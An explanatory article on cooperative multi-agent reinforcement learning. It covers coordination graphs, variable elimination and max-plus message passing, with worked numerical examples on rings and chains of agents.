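# Coordination by message passing in multi-agent reinforcement learning, from coordination graphs to deep networks

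## Why is it hard for a team of agents to choose actions together?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs or robots that choose actions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, the whole team receives one reward, a number that measures how well the team is doing. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) lists power grids, drone swarms, automatic factories and taxi fleets among the applications. At every moment the team must choose a joint action, meaning one action for every agent, and each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Message passing is one way to find a good joint action without checking them all. Each agent exchanges numbers with the few others whose choices affect its own.

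### Learning by one agent

The methods extend reinforcement learning for a single agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that the rewards and probabilities are stationary, meaning they are the same at every time step. This assumption does not hold for a team of learners.

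The agent tries to maximise the sum of its discounted future rewards. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The Q-function, or action-value function, gives the expected discounted future reward of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. An agent that knew its Q-function would only have to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

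Q-learning estimates this function from experience. The agent starts with a table of guesses and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the new state, the maximum is taken over all actions *a′*, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The learning target, *r* + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Suppose the current entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the error is 10 − 5 = 5, and the entry moves to 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but it sometimes takes a random one so that it keeps trying every action. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff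 Propagation*, recall the classical guarantee that the estimates converge to the true values if each combination of state and action has its own table entry and the agent tries every action infinitely often.

A table of Q-values is impractical when the state is a camera image or the map of a game, so deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action, so a single pass is enough to find the maximum. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the learning target. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes two techniques that keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and each update uses a random sample of them. A target network, an older copy of the main network that the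 algorithm refreshes periodically, supplies the Q-values in the learning target so the target does not shift with every update.

### The growth of the joint action space

If the environment has eight agents with six actions each, there are 6⁸, or 1,679,616, joint actions. A ninth agent raises the number to 10,077,696, and with twenty agents it exceeds 3.6 × 10¹⁵. In principle, Q-learning still applies unchanged if we read *a* in the update above as a joint action.

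The difficulty is that Q-learning must maximize over joint actions twice. To act, the team must find the joint action with the highest Q-value in the current state. To learn, the algorithm must find the highest Q-value in the next state, which is part of the learning target. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) points out that computing the target therefore seems intractable, even before considering how the agents will act. Deep Q-learning repeats this search for every transition in the sample. For the eight-agent team, a batch of 32 transitions would require nearly 54 million Q-values, and the network would need an output for each of the 1,679,616 joint actions.

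The agents also get too little experience to learn every entry. Each time step tests one joint action in one state, so a million steps in the same state, without repeating a joint action, would cover about 60 per cent of that state's entries. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that an efficient method has to generalise across joint actions, as image networks generalise across pictures. An unfactored table cannot do this, because updating the entry for one joint action leaves every other entry unchanged.

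### What each agent can see

A multi-agent Markov decision process models a team whose members all see the full state. It is an MDP whose actions are joint actions, and *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) treats it as a cooperative game in which all players share one utility function. If the agents all have the same Q-function, each can work out the best joint action and carry out its own part without communicating. But they need a rule for breaking ties. When two joint actions are equally good, one agent may play its part of the first while its partner plays its part of the second, and the resulting combination can be worthless. Boutilier discusses preventing this through conventions fixed in advance or through learning.

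In most teams, the agents can't see the full state. A robot, for example, has only its own sensors. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models this case. It keeps the states, the joint actions and the common reward, and adds a set of possible observations for each agent, with probabilities that depend on the state and, in some versions, on the joint action. Each agent chooses its action based on its own history of observations and actions. It needs this history because a single observation can leave the state ambiguous; Amato notes that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory. Deep methods usually use a recurrent network to carry a summary of the history from one step to the next.

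Partial observation makes the problem much harder, apart from the number of joint actions. An algorithm can solve an ordinary MDP in time polynomial in the size of the model, but for a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps, the worst-case time is essentially doubly exponential. The number of possible policies helps explain why. Over three steps, an agent with two actions and two possible observations can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and two such agents have 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, each agent can face 31 histories, and the pair has 2⁶² joint policies, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Practical methods do not search all the joint policies, and most do not guarantee an optimal one.

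### One learner or many

The most direct approach is to treat the team as one big agent whose actions are the team's joint actions. Kok and Vlassis describe two versions. A central controller can learn the Q-function and tell each agent what to do, or every agent can learn its own copy of the whole function, using the same random seed to coordinate their exploration. Both versions learn the optimal Q-values in principle, but seven agents with six actions each already need 279,936 Q-values per state, and trying all the joint actions takes a very long time. Every copy of the learner also needs to know what all the other agents did and what rewards they received. With central control, Goldman and Zilberstein (2008) warn that constant exchange with a single controller can saturate the communication network.

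A central learner can avoid considering every combination of actions by choosing the agents' actions one at a time, each based on the choices already made. Eight agents with six actions each then give 48 options to consider instead of 1,679,616. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that controls all its units with one central agent, samples its actions this way. Amato notes the drawback that each agent's choice depends on the earlier ones, so the team needs central control or communication when it acts.

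At the other extreme, each agent runs Q-learning on its own actions and ignores the rest of the team. Claus and Boutilier (1998) called such agents independent learners in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, and contrasted them with joint-action learners, which observe their partners' actions and learn values for joint actions. A joint-action learner is still one agent among several, with beliefs about how the others will act, and not a central controller. For Kok and Vlassis's seven agents, independent learning reduces the number of table entries per state from 279,936 to 42.

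When agents learn independently, the environment seems to each of them to change over time. An agent's Q-value for an action averages over whatever its partners did when it took that action. As the partners learn, they behave differently, so the same action in the same state starts to bring different rewards. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this breaks the assumption of a stationary environment on which single-agent convergence proofs rest, so independent learners may never converge. Deep Q-learning adds another problem when each agent samples separately from its own replay buffer, because the agents then learn from different episodes. Amato reports that early deep methods did better without the buffer. A later remedy is to have all agents sample the same episodes and time steps.

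Averaging also hides how the reward for an agent's action depends on what its partner does. In one of Claus and Boutilier's games, two agents each have two actions, and they earn 10 if their choices match and nothing if they do not. While both explore at random, each agent finds that both of its actions are worth 5 on average, which is correct but does not help it choose. When the agents instead favoured whichever action currently looked better, chance differences broke the tie and the pair soon settled on a match, with each of the two matching pairs chosen in about half the trials. Joint-action learners, which knew the value of each pair of actions, did only slightly better because each still had to weigh its own action by what it expected its partner to do.

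Independent learning has done well on much larger problems too. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested it on a popular set of StarCraft combat tasks. They used a method that adjusts each agent's policy directly instead of deriving it from a Q-function, and it matched or beat the best joint-learning methods of the time. Amato notes that the standard versions of this method let all agents share one network during training, so the agents do not learn wholly alone. The result is evidence against any claim that teams always need an explicit model of joint values. We can conclude less from it about tasks where the value of one agent's action depends on what another does at the same moment, since one benchmark cannot show how often such tasks arise.

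Even for a team of two, designers must choose between a central learner and separate learners. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) pairs an agent that quotes prices with one that manages risk. It avoids a central learner because the product of the two action sets would be intractable. The tradeoff is a non-stationary environment and difficulty in telling which agent's action earned a given reward.

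### Central, decentralised and distributed execution

A team can learn in a simulator, where the training algorithm may use any information, including the true state and every agent's history. When the team later acts outside the simulator, each agent chooses actions using only its own history and sends no messages. Amato calls this arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, by far the most popular in the field, though he knows of no formal definition of it. VDN and QMIX, two well-known methods of this kind, build the team's Q-function from one function per agent so that each agent can maximise its own function.

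One cannot in general train a central policy and then divide it among the agents, because a central policy can make one agent's action depend on what another agent has just seen. Without communication, the first agent doesn't have that information. A central controller avoids this difficulty because it receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. Much the same holds if communication is instantaneous, free and noiseless. The agents then lose nothing by sending every observation to everyone at every step, which turns the Dec-POMDP into a centralised problem. They all have the same information, but they still have to find the best of 1,679,616 joint actions.

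In distributed execution, which lies between the two, agents exchange messages with their neighbours before they act, and no controller directs them. Some papers call methods "fully decentralised" even though their agents communicate throughout; Amato prefers to call these methods distributed or networked. Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr use "distributed" to mean that two agents communicate directly only if they take part in the same local maximisation. Such local maximisations exist only if the team's Q-function is a sum of parts that each involve a few agents. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) treats the whole team as one large MDP and approximates its value as a sum of this kind. A coordination graph records which agents' actions appear together in a part. If all the agents share the same observations, they do not need even these messages, because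 each can run the whole computation itself and read off its own action.

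## How can a team's value function be split up and maximised exactly?

### Coordination graphs

In many teams, the value of an agent's action depends directly on what a few other agents do. A warehouse robot has to avoid the robots in its own aisle, but it can usually ignore those at the far end of the building. A coordination graph, which Guestrin and colleagues introduced in 2001, represents such a team. It has one node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that must coordinate directly. In its most common form, the value of a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is

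u(a) = Σ fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum runs over the agents and the second over the edges. Böhmer and colleagues call fᵢ a utility function and fᵢⱼ a payoff function. A utility function gives the part of the team's value that depends on one agent's action, and a payoff function gives the part that depends on the actions of two agents joined by an edge. Both count towards the whole team's value, so a payoff is not a private reward for the two agents. When the environment has states, every function also depends on the state, and u(a) is the team's Q-function in the current state.

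The split greatly reduces storage. For a ring of eight agents with six actions each, it stores eight payoff tables of 36 entries and eight utility tables of six entries, a total of 336 numbers per state instead of 1,679,616. Learning also becomes easier because joint actions share entries. Each entry of f₁₂ contributes to the value of 46,656 joint actions, so correcting that entry changes the estimates for all of them.

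The same function can have several coordination graphs. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding an edge to a valid graph gives another valid graph, since the new payoff function can be zero everywhere. They also note that a connected graph doesn't need utility functions, because each agent's utility can be added to the payoff function on one of that agent's edges. The computation needed to find the best joint action depends on which edges the graph has, and fewer edges are better.

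In the general version, a local function may depend on any subset of the agents, which Guestrin and colleagues call its scope. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) calls such a subset a region. An ordinary graph cannot clearly show scopes of more than two agents. A triangle of three agents could stand for three pairwise payoff functions or for one function of all three actions. If each agent has six actions, the three pairwise functions need 108 numbers in total and the single function needs 216.

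A factor graph removes the ambiguity by using one kind of node for agents and another for payoff functions. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (2012) draws the agents as circles and the functions as squares, and links each function to the agents in its scope. For four agents in a ring, with round brackets for agents and square brackets for functions, the factor graph looks like this:

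```
 (1)---[f12]---(2)
  |             |
[f13]         [f24]
  |             |
 (3)---[f34]---(4)
```

A function of three actions would be drawn as a single square with three links. Kok and Vlassis describe how to convert such a function into pairwise payoffs by adding an artificial agent. Its actions are the combinations of the three real agents' actions, and extra payoff functions force it to agree with their choices. In the example above, the artificial agent would have 216 actions, so the conversion does not make the problem smaller.

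### Deriving the graph from a known system

A designer can draw the graph by hand, for instance by joining robots that share an aisle, or derive it from a model of the environment if one is available. *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments* (Guestrin, 2003) illustrates the second approach with a ring of computers. Each computer has its own administrator, an agent that decides at every step whether to reboot it. A dead computer makes the next one in the ring more likely to fail.

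The following probabilities come from a simpler version of the problem with a single administrator. A rebooted machine is certain to be working at the next step. A working machine that is not rebooted keeps working with probability 0.9 if the machine before it in the ring works, and with probability 0.5 if that machine is dead. The next status of machine 2 therefore depends only on the current status of machines 1 and 2 and on whether administrator 2 reboots it.

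Suppose that the team's long-term value is approximately a weighted sum of basis functions, each of which depends on the status of one or two machines. Backprojection takes a basis function *h* of the next state and computes its expected value as a function *g* of the current state and actions:

g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

The sum depends only on the next statuses of the machines that *h* depends on, so it doesn't have to run over every possible next state of the whole ring. Those statuses in turn depend on only a few current statuses and actions. For example, let *h* be 1 if machine 2 is working and 0 otherwise, and suppose all the machines are working now. Then *g* is 1 if administrator 2 reboots and 0.9 if not. No other agent's action affects *g*, so this basis function produces a utility function.

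Now let *h* be 1 if machines 2 and 3 are both working and 0 otherwise. Its backprojection is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if neither administrator reboots, 0.9 if one does, and 1 if both do. This is a payoff function, so it puts an edge between agents 2 and 3. A sum of two utility functions, one per agent, could not reproduce it exactly. In such a sum, the values for "neither" and "both" would add up to the same total as the two values for "one", but here 0.81 + 1 = 1.81 and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

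Each local part of the Q-function is a local reward plus the discounted, weighted backprojections assigned to that agent. The coordination graph therefore depends on the designer's choice of basis functions as well as on the environment. For the ring of computers, one-machine basis functions give a graph with no edges, so the administrators can act without coordinating, while two-machine functions require neighbours to coordinate. The weights on the backprojections come from a linear program, which *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) shrinks to a manageable size by a step similar to variable elimination.

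The benefit of the extra edges is unclear in the smallest cases. Guestrin compared the one-machine and two-machine functions with the optimal policy on a fuller version of the problem, in which the team earns rewards for finished computing jobs. With three machines, the optimal value per agent was 4.16. The two-machine functions reached 4.16 ± 0.16 and the one-machine functions 3.96 ± 0.24, a difference within the margins of error. On larger star-shaped networks, the two-machine functions did better than the one-machine functions, which already did better than two earlier methods that shared rewards or values between neighbours.

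The true value function usually does not split up this neatly, even if the environment does. A failure in machine 1 endangers machine 2 at the next step, machine 3 at the step after that, and eventually the whole ring, so the long-term value can depend on all the machines together. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action. Collisions and other interactions then affect only the rewards. Where the assumption fails, the sum is an approximation, and maximising it exactly finds the best joint action according to that approximation.

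### Variable elimination

Variable elimination finds the highest value of the sum, and a joint action that achieves it, by maximising over one agent at a time. The method dates from the 1970s, when its name was non-serial dynamic programming, and a nearly identical procedure answers queries in Bayesian networks. The agents first insert the current state into their local functions, so that only actions remain as variables. They then repeat three steps:

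1. Pick an agent and collect every function that depends on its action.
2. For each combination of actions by the other agents in those functions, find the agent's best action. Record the resulting value in a new table, and the action itself in a best-response table.
3. Replace the collected functions with the new value table and remove the agent from the graph.

Removing the last agent leaves a single number, the maximum value. The agents then choose their actions in reverse order. The last agent removed picks its best action, and each earlier one looks up its own action in its best-response table.

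The result is exact because functions that do not depend on an agent's action are constant during the maximisation over that action, and constants can be moved outside a maximisation without changing the total. The maximisation over agent 4's action can therefore skip every function that does not contain a₄. The same is true for every agent, so the method finds the maximum whatever the order of elimination.

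### A ring of four agents

Guestrin and colleagues explain the method in symbols on a ring of four agents. The example below uses the same ring with illustrative numbers. Each agent has actions 0 and 1, there are no utility functions, and the four payoff functions have these values:

| Payoff function | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁₂(a₁, a₂) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| f₂₄(a₂, a₄) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
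| f₁₃(a₁, a₃) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| f₃₄(a₃, a₄) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Agent 4 goes first. Its action appears in f₂₄ and f₃₄, so it adds these two functions and maximises over a₄. This gives a new table e₄, which depends on the actions of agents 2 and 3.

| a₂, a₃ | Sum if a₄ = 0 | Sum if a₄ = 1 | e₄(a₂, a₃) | Best a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 | 0 |
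| 1, 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 6 | 0 |

Agent 4 has worked out what it would do in each case and the resulting value, but it has not chosen an action yet. The remaining problem is to maximise f₁₂ + f₁₃ + e₄ over the actions of the other three agents. Agent 3's action appears in f₁₃ and e₄, so agent 3 adds those two and maximises over its own action, which gives a table e₃ over the actions of agents 1 and 2.

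| a₁, a₂ | Sum if a₃ = 0 | Sum if a₃ = 1 | e₃(a₁, a₂) | Best a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | 1 |

Agent 2 now adds f₁₂ and e₃, which leaves a table with one entry for each action of agent 1.

| a₁ | Sum if a₂ = 0 | Sum if a₂ = 1 | e₂(a₁) | Best a₂ |
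|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 13 | 1 |

Agent 1 picks action 1, which is worth 13. In the reverse pass, agent 2's best response to a₁ = 1 is action 1. Agent 3's best response to (1, 1) is also action 1, and agent 4's best response to a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 1 is action 0. The best joint action is therefore (1, 1, 1, 0). Its payoffs sum to 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13, which matches the value of agent 1's choice.

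The best joint action does not give every edge its highest payoff. Agents 1 and 2 could earn 4 on their edge by both choosing 0, and agents 2 and 4 could earn 3 on theirs by choosing 0 and 1. A team that maximised these two payoffs might settle on (0, 0, 0, 1), which is worth 10. Any change by a single agent would then lower the total, to 9 at best. Variable elimination doesn't get stuck there because each table covers every combination of the neighbours' actions.

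Checking all 16 joint actions would take 48 additions and 15 comparisons, or 63 operations. Elimination takes 20 additions and 11 comparisons, or 31 operations. Guestrin gives totals of 63 and 23 for a ring of this kind; the 23 matches a count that leaves out the eight comparisons for the first two agents. The saving is modest with four agents, but it grows quickly with the size of the ring.

The agents can do this without a central controller. Agent 4 can obtain f₂₄ from agent 2 and f₃₄ from agent 3, compute e₄, and send it to one of them. The agents can also handle ties, as long as they communicate. Kok and Vlassis let an agent with several equally good responses pick one at random, since it tells the others its choice before they choose theirs.

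Ding and colleagues apply the same structure to learned policies. Their agents choose in a fixed order, and each agent's policy may depend on the actions of some agents that have already chosen. An agent must know the action of every earlier agent that shares an edge with it or with any later agent. Ding and colleagues prove that the joint policy is optimal if every agent has this information, the coordination graph fits the policy's Q-function, and no agent can improve its response to any combination of state and observed actions. For the ring in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, agent 2 needs a₁, agent 3 needs a₁ and a₂, and agent 4 needs a₂ and a₃, which are the inputs of the best-response tables above. In the usual one-at-a-time scheme, every agent takes all the earlier choices into account, so agent 4 would also use a₁.

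### Induced width and the order of elimination

Agents 2 and 3 share no payoff function at the start of the example. Eliminating agent 4 adds an edge between them, because agent 4's best response depends on both their actions. They now share e₄ and can no longer choose separately. In general, eliminating an agent connects all its remaining neighbours to one another, so agents that had no reason to coordinate at first may have to exchange tables.

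The induced width of an elimination order is the largest number of other agents that any agent has to consider when it is eliminated. Some papers also count the eliminated agent, which makes the width one larger. If the width is *w* and every agent has *k* actions, the largest maximisation covers *k*ʷ⁺¹ combinations of actions. Computation grows exponentially with the width, but only linearly with the number of agents if the width stays fixed.

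A chain has width 1 if elimination starts at one end. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a chain of 20 agents with five actions each. There are about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions, but elimination needs only 19 maximisations over 25 combinations each, or 475 operations. A ring has width 2, because removing an agent joins its two neighbours and leaves a smaller ring. For a ring of eight agents with six actions each, elimination covers 1,338 combinations instead of 1,679,616. If every one of the eight agents shares an edge with every other, the first elimination involves all of them and covers every joint action. The payoffs and utilities still take only 1,056 numbers to store, so a compact description does not guarantee an easy maximisation.

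The order of elimination doesn't change the answer, but it can affect the amount of computation as much as the graph does. Suppose one of the eight agents is a hub that shares an edge with each of the other seven, and there are no other edges. If the outer agents are eliminated first, each has to consider only the hub, and the whole elimination covers 258 combinations. If the hub is eliminated first, it has to consider all seven outer agents at once, and the method again covers every joint action.

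Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for all graphs. Practical programs use rules of thumb, such as always removing the agent with the fewest neighbours. This rule gives the right order for the hub, but some graphs have no good order. Kok and Vlassis applied this rule to random graphs of 15 agents. The mean induced width rose from 1.23 when agents had between one and two neighbours on average to 6.37 when they had between four and five, because elimination kept adding edges. With ten actions per agent, the tables did not fit in the computer's memory for 466 of the 700 graphs in which agents had more than four neighbours on average.

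Exact maximisation is hard for some graphs, whatever method is used. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021) shows that when every pair of agents shares an edge, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a certain fraction of the best value. That fraction shrinks roughly as log *A* / √*A* as the number of actions *A* grows. Graphs without cycles can be solved exactly in polynomial time. A team with a dense graph must therefore remove edges, exploit other structure in the payoffs, or accept an approximate method such as max-plus.

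### Rules that apply only in some situations

One such structure is that many agents need to coordinate only occasionally. Suppose two robots lose 1,000 points if they meet face to face in a narrow hallway and both move forward. A payoff table has to list every combination of their positions and actions, although only one of those situations matters. *Context Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller, 2002) replaces the table with value rules. Each rule has a context, which fixes the values of some state variables and actions, and a number, which counts towards the team's value whenever the context holds. The hallway needs a single rule, with a value of −1,000. When several rules apply at once, their values add up.

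The coordination graph then changes with the state. Before maximising, the agents discard every rule whose context conflicts with the current state. When one of the robots is outside the hallway, they drop the rule, and the edge between the two robots disappears unless another rule connects them. Each agent has to observe only the state variables in its own rules.

Edges can also disappear during the elimination, depending on the numbers in the rules. Guestrin gives an example with six agents that each choose whether to act. After the agents discard the rules that do not fit the current state, three rules involving agent 1 remain. The team gains 5 if agent 1 acts and agent 2 does not, 4 if agent 1 acts and agent 5 does not, and 3 if agent 4 acts while agents 1 and 2 do not.

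Acting is never worse for agent 1. If agent 2 does not act, acting brings at least 5 and not acting brings at most 3. If agent 2 does act, not acting brings nothing. Agent 1 can therefore always act, which leaves two rules, worth 5 if agent 2 does not act and 4 if agent 5 does not act. Neither rule involves agent 4, so eliminating agent 1 creates no edge between agent 4 and the others. With tables, eliminating agent 1 would have produced a 16-entry table over agents 2, 4, 5 and 6. It would include agent 6 only because agent 5's table also covers agent 6's action.

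Designers can simplify the graph further by dropping rules with small values. In the same example, one rule adds 0.1 if agents 2 and 3 both act. Without it, these two agents no longer need to communicate, and the joint action the team chooses is at most 0.1 worse than the best one.

Rules take more effort to handle than tables, so they save time only when much of the coordination depends on the situation. Guestrin and colleagues compared the time needed to compute the local values on networks of computers. On a ring in which machines could affect both neighbours, rules took about twice as long as tables. On a star in which every machine could send bad data to one central machine, the time for tables grew exponentially with the number of machines, while the time for rules grew only quadratically.

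Guestrin also tested the rules on a simulated construction crew whose members have different skills and must build and maintain houses. With four agents and two houses, the problem had 33,554,432 states and 1,024 joint actions. Some backprojections depended on up to 11 variables, which made tables impractical, but the rule-based method computed a policy in 33.7 minutes. In two one-house problems small enough to solve exactly, its policies were worth 6,650 and 6,653, against optimal values of 6,653 and 6,654.

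## How do agents find a good joint action by passing messages?

Max-plus avoids the large tables that make variable elimination slow on dense graphs by having each agent deal with its neighbours one at a time. The agent repeatedly sends each neighbour an updated list of numbers, one for each of that neighbour's actions, until the numbers settle or time runs out. The resulting joint action is optimal if the coordination graph has no cycles, but may not be otherwise.

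### The messages

The message from agent *i* to its neighbour *j* is

μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ fᵢ(aᵢ) + fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ μₖᵢ(aᵢ) ]

The sum runs over all of agent *i*'s neighbours *k* except *j*. For each action that *j* might take, agent *i* finds the action of its own that gives the highest total of its utility, its payoff with *j* and the values its other neighbours have sent. The message is an estimate of what agent *i*, and the agents whose information reaches *j* through *i*, can contribute if *j* takes that action. Agent *i* leaves out *j*'s message because *j* would otherwise receive its own numbers back. All messages start at zero.

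To choose an action, agent *i* adds up everything it has received, this time from all its neighbours, and takes the action with the highest total:

gᵢ(aᵢ) = fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ μⱼᵢ(aᵢ)

With *k* actions per agent, a message contains *k* numbers, and computing it requires checking *k*² pairs of actions, however many neighbours the sender has. If eight agents have six actions each and every pair of agents shares an edge, one round of max-plus sends 56 messages and checks 2,016 pairs of actions, whereas variable elimination would check all 1,679,616 joint actions. Kok and Vlassis also point out that max-plus sends messages only along the original edges, while elimination adds new ones.

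Max-plus, which many papers call max-sum, comes from probabilistic modelling. A graphical model gives the probability of a set of values for many variables as a product of local functions. A common task is to find the most probable set of values, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) assignment. If each joint action a has probability proportional to exp u(a), where u(a) is the sum of its utilities and payoffs, the exponential turns that sum into a product, and the most probable joint action is the one with the highest value. Judea Pearl devised a message-passing scheme that finds the MAP assignment on graphs without cycles. This scheme, max-product, multiplies local functions. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and gives max-plus, so results about max-product carry over to coordination graphs with finite payoffs.

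### A chain of four agents

Removing the edge between agents 3 and 4 from the ring in the previous section leaves a chain in the order 4, 2, 1, 3. The payoff f₁₂ is 4 for the actions (0,0) and 3 for (1,1). The payoff f₂₄ is 3 for (0,1) and 2 for (1,0), and f₁₃ is 3 for (0,0) and 4 for (1,1). All other combinations have a payoff of 0.

Agent 4 has only one neighbour. If agent 2 plays 0, agent 4 can earn 3 by playing 1, and if agent 2 plays 1, agent 4 can earn 2 by playing 0. It sends agent 2 the message (3, 2). Agent 2 adds these numbers to f₁₂ and maximises over its own action:

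| a₁ | Sum if a₂ = 0 | Sum if a₂ = 1 | Message to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |

Agent 3 sends agent 1 the message (3, 4). Agent 1's totals are 7 + 3 = 10 for action 0 and 5 + 4 = 9 for action 1, so it plays action 0. Messages also travel the other way, so agent 1 sends (7, 7) to agent 2, whose totals are then (10, 9). Agent 3's totals are (10, 9) and agent 4's are (9, 10). The joint action is (0, 0, 0, 1), which is worth 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

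Each total is the highest value the whole team can reach if that agent takes that action. For example, agent 1's total for action 1 is 9, which is the value of the joint action (1, 1, 1, 0). This holds on every tree (a connected graph without cycles). Cutting an edge of a tree splits it into two parts, and the message along that edge gives the best value of the sender's part for each action of the receiver. Messages from agents with a single neighbour are correct immediately, messages that depend only on those are correct in the next round, and so on across the tree.

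If an agent has two equally good actions, the agents can still find an optimal joint action by announcing their choices in a fixed order. Kok and Vlassis, in *Using the Max-Plus Algorithm for Multiagent Decision Making in Coordination Graphs*, tested max-plus on 24 trees of 100 agents with four actions each. When the agents sent messages in the order of variable elimination and then in reverse, they always found the optimum after two iterations, and max-plus was equivalent to variable elimination. With a random order, they needed a few more iterations.

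### A message that returns to its sender

The next example restores the edge between agents 3 and 4, with a payoff of 2 for (0,0) and 4 for (1,0). The best joint action is again (1, 1, 1, 0), with a total payoff of 13. The table lists the messages sent in one direction around the ring, starting with agent 1.

| Lap | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 3 | From 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (5, 7) | (7, 9) | (10, 13) |
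| 2 | (14, 16) | (18, 17) | (20, 22) | (23, 26) |
| 3 | (27, 29) | (31, 30) | (33, 35) | (36, 39) |

Agent 1 ignores agent 2's message when it writes to agent 2, but its own numbers come back through agents 4 and 3, so it counts the same payoffs again. From the second lap on, each lap adds 13, the value of the best joint action, to every number.

A message can also contain a value that no joint action achieves. In the opposite direction, the first lap ends with agent 2 sending (12, 13) to agent 1. The 12 is the value for agent 1 playing 0, but no joint action with that choice is worth more than 10. It comes from the sum 4 + 4 + 0 + 4, which would require agent 1 to play 1 with agent 3 and 0 with agent 2 at the same time.

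The error does no harm here, because the differences between the two numbers in each message stop changing after the second lap and all four agents choose their part of (1, 1, 1, 0). But message passing can fail in a triangle of three agents. Suppose each pair earns 1 if its two actions differ, and agent 1 gains another 0.2 by playing 0. At most two of the three pairs can differ, but a route that goes around the triangle twice can collect 1 at every step by alternating between actions 0 and 1, so that each agent plays a different action on each lap. If all the agents send their messages at the same time, agent 1's preferred action switches every three rounds and never settles.

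In a graph with a single cycle, after enough rounds, the messages follow the best repeating route around the cycle. They converge if each agent's action on that route is the same on every lap, and they oscillate otherwise. Zivan, Lev and Galiki (2020) restate this general rule, which dates from 2001, in *Beyond Trees*.

### What is known about graphs with cycles

On a graph with one cycle, if the messages converge, the joint action they give is optimal. Weiss and Freeman, in *On the optimality of solutions of the max-product belief propagation algorithm*, extended part of this result to graphs with any number of cycles. Their theorem assumes that the messages have reached a fixed point, where another round changes nothing except perhaps a constant added to all the numbers in a message, and that every agent has a single best action there. Under these conditions, changing the actions of a group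 of agents cannot raise the team's value if the connections among those agents contain at most one cycle in each connected part.

The proof unrolls the graph into a large tree in which each agent appears many times. Each interior copy has the same neighbours as the original agent. Max-plus solves this tree exactly. If a tree-shaped group of agents in the original graph could improve the team's value by changing its actions, its copy in the unrolled tree could do the same, which contradicts the optimality of the tree's solution. A cycle becomes a long chain that repeats the same agents. Any improvement on the cycle would count once per repetition, so on a long enough chain it would outweigh any loss at the two ends.

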